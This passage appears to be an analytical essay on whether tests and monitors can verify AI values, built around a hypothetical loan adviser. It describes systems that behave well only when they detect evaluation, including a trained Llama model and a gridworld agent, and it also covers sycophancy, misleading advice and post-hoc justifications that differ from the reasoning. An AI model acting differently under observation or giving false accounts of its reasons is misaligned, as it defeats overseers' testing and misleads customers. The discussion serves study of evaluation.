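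Suppose a regulator tests two advisers with 1,000 fictional customers who all have the same postcode. One adviser follows the 30% rule for everybody, while the other follows it only for that postcode. The regulator gets the same results from both, and could not tell them apart by testing another 10,000 customers from that postcode.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem rests on three assumptions:

- the evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions;
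- the system can vary its behaviour with a signal correlated with the evaluation, such as the postcode;
- at least two possible dispositions produce the same behaviour in all the tested interactions but different behaviour elsewhere.

Write π(a | h, z) for the probability that a system takes action a after history h and signal z. If two dispositions θ and θ′ have the same π for every history and signal that can occur in the test, then

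P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of test results D.

No test based on D can distinguish between dispositions that would have produced the same results, so compliance shows only that the system has one of them. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The signal is not strictly necessary, but it explains why a system's good behaviour might coincide with the tests and why more tests of the same kind would not help.

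Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. In the tests, guardrails always surrounded the safe route. One version of the agent always avoided the lava, while another took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. Across 100,000 test runs each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

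In a second experiment, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output the label "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced normal use. When the announcements were worded as in training, the model chose the intended label for every new prompt. When they were reworded, it chose the intended label in 459 of 2,880 cases and produced no valid label in about two thirds.

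Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained the system to behave differently depending on whether it was under evaluation. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce such a system, but not that ordinary training does. A tester who tried both announcements would also have found the difference immediately.

The bank can narrow the gap by making tests resemble real use. Let I be the amount of information that the adviser's inputs give about whether it is in a test, measured in natural units, and let V be the largest difference between the probabilities of any response in tests and in real use. If tests and real cases are equally common, Santos-Grueiro shows that

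V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.005, the overall refusal rate can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The bank could reduce I by mixing fictional applications into the ordinary queue. The bound applies to the average over all customers, so the adviser could still treat a small group badly.

A monitor is less vulnerable than a test because it stays in place during real use. If an adviser follows the 30% rule only when the regulator is testing it, the monitor will block the wrongful refusals it attempts afterwards.

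Santos-Grueiro suggests that records of a system's internal activity could help distinguish dispositions that produce the same behaviour, but does not claim that current methods are good enough for guarantees. The suggestion is consistent with Pérez-Acle's theorem, because inspecting a program's internals can reveal that it contains a switch even though no method can determine the future behaviour of every program.

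### Lies, motives and explanations

Some values concern a system's inner states as well as its behaviour. Suppose the adviser tells customer B, "You do not qualify for our 3.1% rate", although B does. A monitor with access to the bank's rules can determine that the statement is false, but not whether it is a lie in the usual sense, which requires the speaker to believe it is false. The adviser might have misread the rules, or it might represent them correctly and mislead B because its training rewarded expensive loans. It might also have no beliefs at all. All three systems could produce the same trace, and a monitor that observes only the trace must give them the same verdict.

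A monitor that blocks false statements about rates would protect B in every case, but it would not enforce sincerity. It would block honest mistakes and let through true statements that the adviser believed were false.

Behaviour can still provide evidence about sincerity. Santos-Grueiro discusses sycophancy, the tendency of language models to adapt their answers to what users seem to believe. Agreement can look like helpfulness, so testers need cases where agreeing would be wrong. The bank could submit the same question from a customer who expects a fixed rate to be cheaper and from one who expects it to cost more. If the adviser agrees with both, its answers depend on the customer's opinion. If it gives both the right answer, it has passed this test but might still flatter customers about something else.

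Inputs and outputs also cannot fully show whether a system acts for the right reasons. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) describes a distinction by Haas and colleagues between moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One AI adviser might grant customer A a loan because A can afford it, and another because A's surname resembles those of past borrowers who repaid. The bank can tell the two advisers apart by running a copy of each again with a different surname. This test would not reveal whether an adviser treats customers fairly out of concern for them or only because doing so was rewarded in training.

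According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), current language models lack moral competence if such competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. On that view, no norm could make the adviser act from the right motive, but its decisions could still be fair.

A model's explanation of a decision does not establish why it made that decision. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas and compared the reasoning written before each verdict with the justification given afterwards. For each model they could compare, the main type of argument differed in at least 20% of dilemmas. This does not prove that the justifications were false, because a decision can have several reasons and the language model that classified the arguments could have misclassified some. Even a justification that matches the written reasoning may be false,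 since that reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer. For two of the models, only a summary of the reasoning was available. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which studied 13 models, found that some justified their choices with more advanced moral principles than the choices reflected.

Even if every refusal carries a reason, as the norm requires, that reason can be true of the customer without correctly explaining the decision. Suppose a customer earns $5,000 a month and would pay $1,800 a month on a loan, or 36% of income. The adviser refuses the loan and writes, correctly, that the payments exceed 30% of income. To test this explanation, the bank can run a copy of the adviser without the monitor and change only the income to $7,200, which lowers the figure to 25%. If the copy still refuses, the explanation left out another sufficient reason. If it grants the loan,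 income mattered, but the customer's postcode may have mattered too.

The bank could instead have ordinary software refuse exactly those loans whose payments exceed 30% of income and write the letter. The stated reason would then be the real one, but the adviser would no longer be making the decision.

### When conduct is enough

One reply is that law and institutions often regulate conduct without examining motives. A speed limit applies equally to cautious drivers and those who slow down only for cameras. The German competition authority took the same approach to Lufthansa's automated fares.

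Monitoring inputs and outputs is enough when a value protects people from what a system does, the norm covers all the relevant conduct, and the monitor controls every route by which the system could break it. The 30% rule can work this way. A customer who qualifies needs the loan, and gets it whether the adviser means well, is indifferent or is merely supervised. For statements about rates, a ban on false statements may be better than a ban on lies, because an honest mistake costs the customer just as much.

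Regulating conduct works less well when an institution relies on good judgement in cases its rules do not cover. A bank that moves its adviser from mortgages to pensions needs to know whether the adviser treated customers fairly for reasons that still apply, or only followed rules about mortgages. UAB, the American university of one of Haas's co-authors, gives the example of using AI to allocate organ transplants. Haas and colleagues argue that moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a system will behave well reliably and at scale. Enforceable rules for every case would reduce the need for such evidence, but few institutions can write them.

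People sometimes care about the inner state as well. A bank can require its adviser to send an apology after every wrongful refusal, and a monitor can ensure that the letter goes out. But a customer may also want the adviser to be sorry, and no rule about letters can ensure that. The law sometimes considers inner states too. Fraud typically requires that the person knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Courts infer this from documents, testimony and behaviour over time, and they can be wrong.
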